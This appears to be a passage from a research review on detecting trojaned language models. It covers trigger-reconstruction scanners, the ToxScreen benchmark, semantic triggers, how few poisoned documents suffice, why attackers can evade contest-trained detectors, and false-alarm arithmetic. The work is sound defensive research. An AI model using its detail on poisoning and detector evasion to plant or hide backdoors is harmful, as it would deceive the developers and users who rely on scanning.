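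*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models whose poisoning took effect whenever the user asked for a certain task. The scanner flagged none of them, though it did detect two other models that had explicit triggers. Its median suspicion score was 0.14 for the 18 models and 0.17 for clean ones. The text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed a problem that the scoring could not detect, because the scoring is based on finding a trigger string.

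Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger collection, with about 800 trojaned models based on six public models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single token, a phrase, a writing style and any mention of a certain person. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing that a model has been fine-tuned. Detectors may have done that in the 2022 challenge.

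The researchers assumed a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. In a simpler test, which did better, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

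That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a real defender could not put the planted trigger on the list. A defender could test every individual token, but not every phrase. In one model, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking the trigger first was meaningless.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculate a number σ that measures how strongly the input is coupled to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing. For a candidate c, they compare

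ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

They argue that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ drops and ρ is low, while most jailbreaks leave ρ higher. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. This could be a function trace, and it needs no clean reference model. But the limit is 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so the separation needs to be checked on models that were not used to choose the limit.

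Triggers based on meaning also respond to phrases the researchers didn't plant. A Llama model poisoned with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of tests. This gives a defender more chances to find the behaviour by accident, but makes the planted trigger harder to identify. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a known bad action. Their methods worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

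### Trojans outside research

Researchers planted every trojan in these tests. There is much less evidence about real attackers, and two kinds of attack are easy to confuse. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program on the user's computer. Microsoft treats this as a well-understood risk, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. An attacker can instead plant a trojan in the model's weights, where there is no program for a malware scanner to find. Finding malware in a model file is therefore not evidence that anyone has trojaned its weights.

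None of the works discussed so far, including TrojAI's final report, documents a confirmed case of a malicious weight trojan outside research, and Microsoft named no real case when it presented its scanner in February 2026. No published detection rate therefore comes from a real attacker's trojan. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such trojans don't exist, because a well-made one stays dormant and few users scan for them.

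A shortage of poisoned data is unlikely to hold attackers back. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments, about 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the backdoor only made the models output gibberish. Those 250 would be one in 40,000 documents in a collection of ten million, and one in four million in a collection of a billion.

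Hughes and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 poisoned examples for each kind of attack when fine-tuning. Their strongest trojans for making a model speak badly of a named person worked in 55% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. But so few examples were not always enough, as trojans that turned answers negative worked 83% of the time in the smallest model and only 8% in the largest.

The contests generally used much heavier poisoning. The 2024 language-model contest, for example, poisoned a quarter of the training data. Heavy poisoning ensures that the trojan works, but it may also make the trojan more conspicuous than one learned from a few documents among millions.

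Contest organizers need hundreds or thousands of working trojans at a reasonable cost, so they automate the process and draw triggers and settings from a limited range. They publish labelled examples and stop changing the models once entrants submit their detectors. An attacker needs only one trojan and can put far more effort into it. The attacker may also know which detectors the defender uses, and the defender has no examples of the attacker's work. As Yan and colleagues point out, an attacker has to train the model only once, and may accept a less reliable trojan if it is harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient detector can find in some kinds of model.

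An attacker who uploads a doctored model controls its whole training. Someone who plants poisoned pages on the web can't choose the training settings or test the finished weights before release, and the developer may filter out the pages. Trojans planted this way also pose their own problems for detectors. They enter during pretraining, so there may be no earlier clean model to compare with, and the broad training data may also prevent the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models.

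### How many alarms would be right

Even a detector that kept its contest accuracy outside the contest would have trouble with the rarity of trojans. As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. If a share π of all models is trojaned, the share of alarms that are right is

0.95π / [0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)]

In most contest rounds, about half the models were trojaned. The true share in public libraries is unknown, so the other rows are assumptions:

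| Share of models with a trojan | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a library of a million models holds 100 trojaned ones. The detector finds 95 of them and also flags 49,995 clean models.

For half of those alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 10,500. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 31,500 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI made fewer than 10,000 clean models in total. Microsoft's scanner was tested on 13, which is far too few. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

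A flagged model in the last row is still 19 times as likely to be trojaned as a model picked at random, so the alarms are of some use. A user could run further detectors on the flagged models. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 3.5% of the models that both flagged would be trojaned, and a third such detector would raise the share to 41%. But detectors often make the same mistakes, as they did on some of TrojAI's clean models. If a scanner returns a working trigger, the user can test it, although the trigger may belong to a natural trojan.
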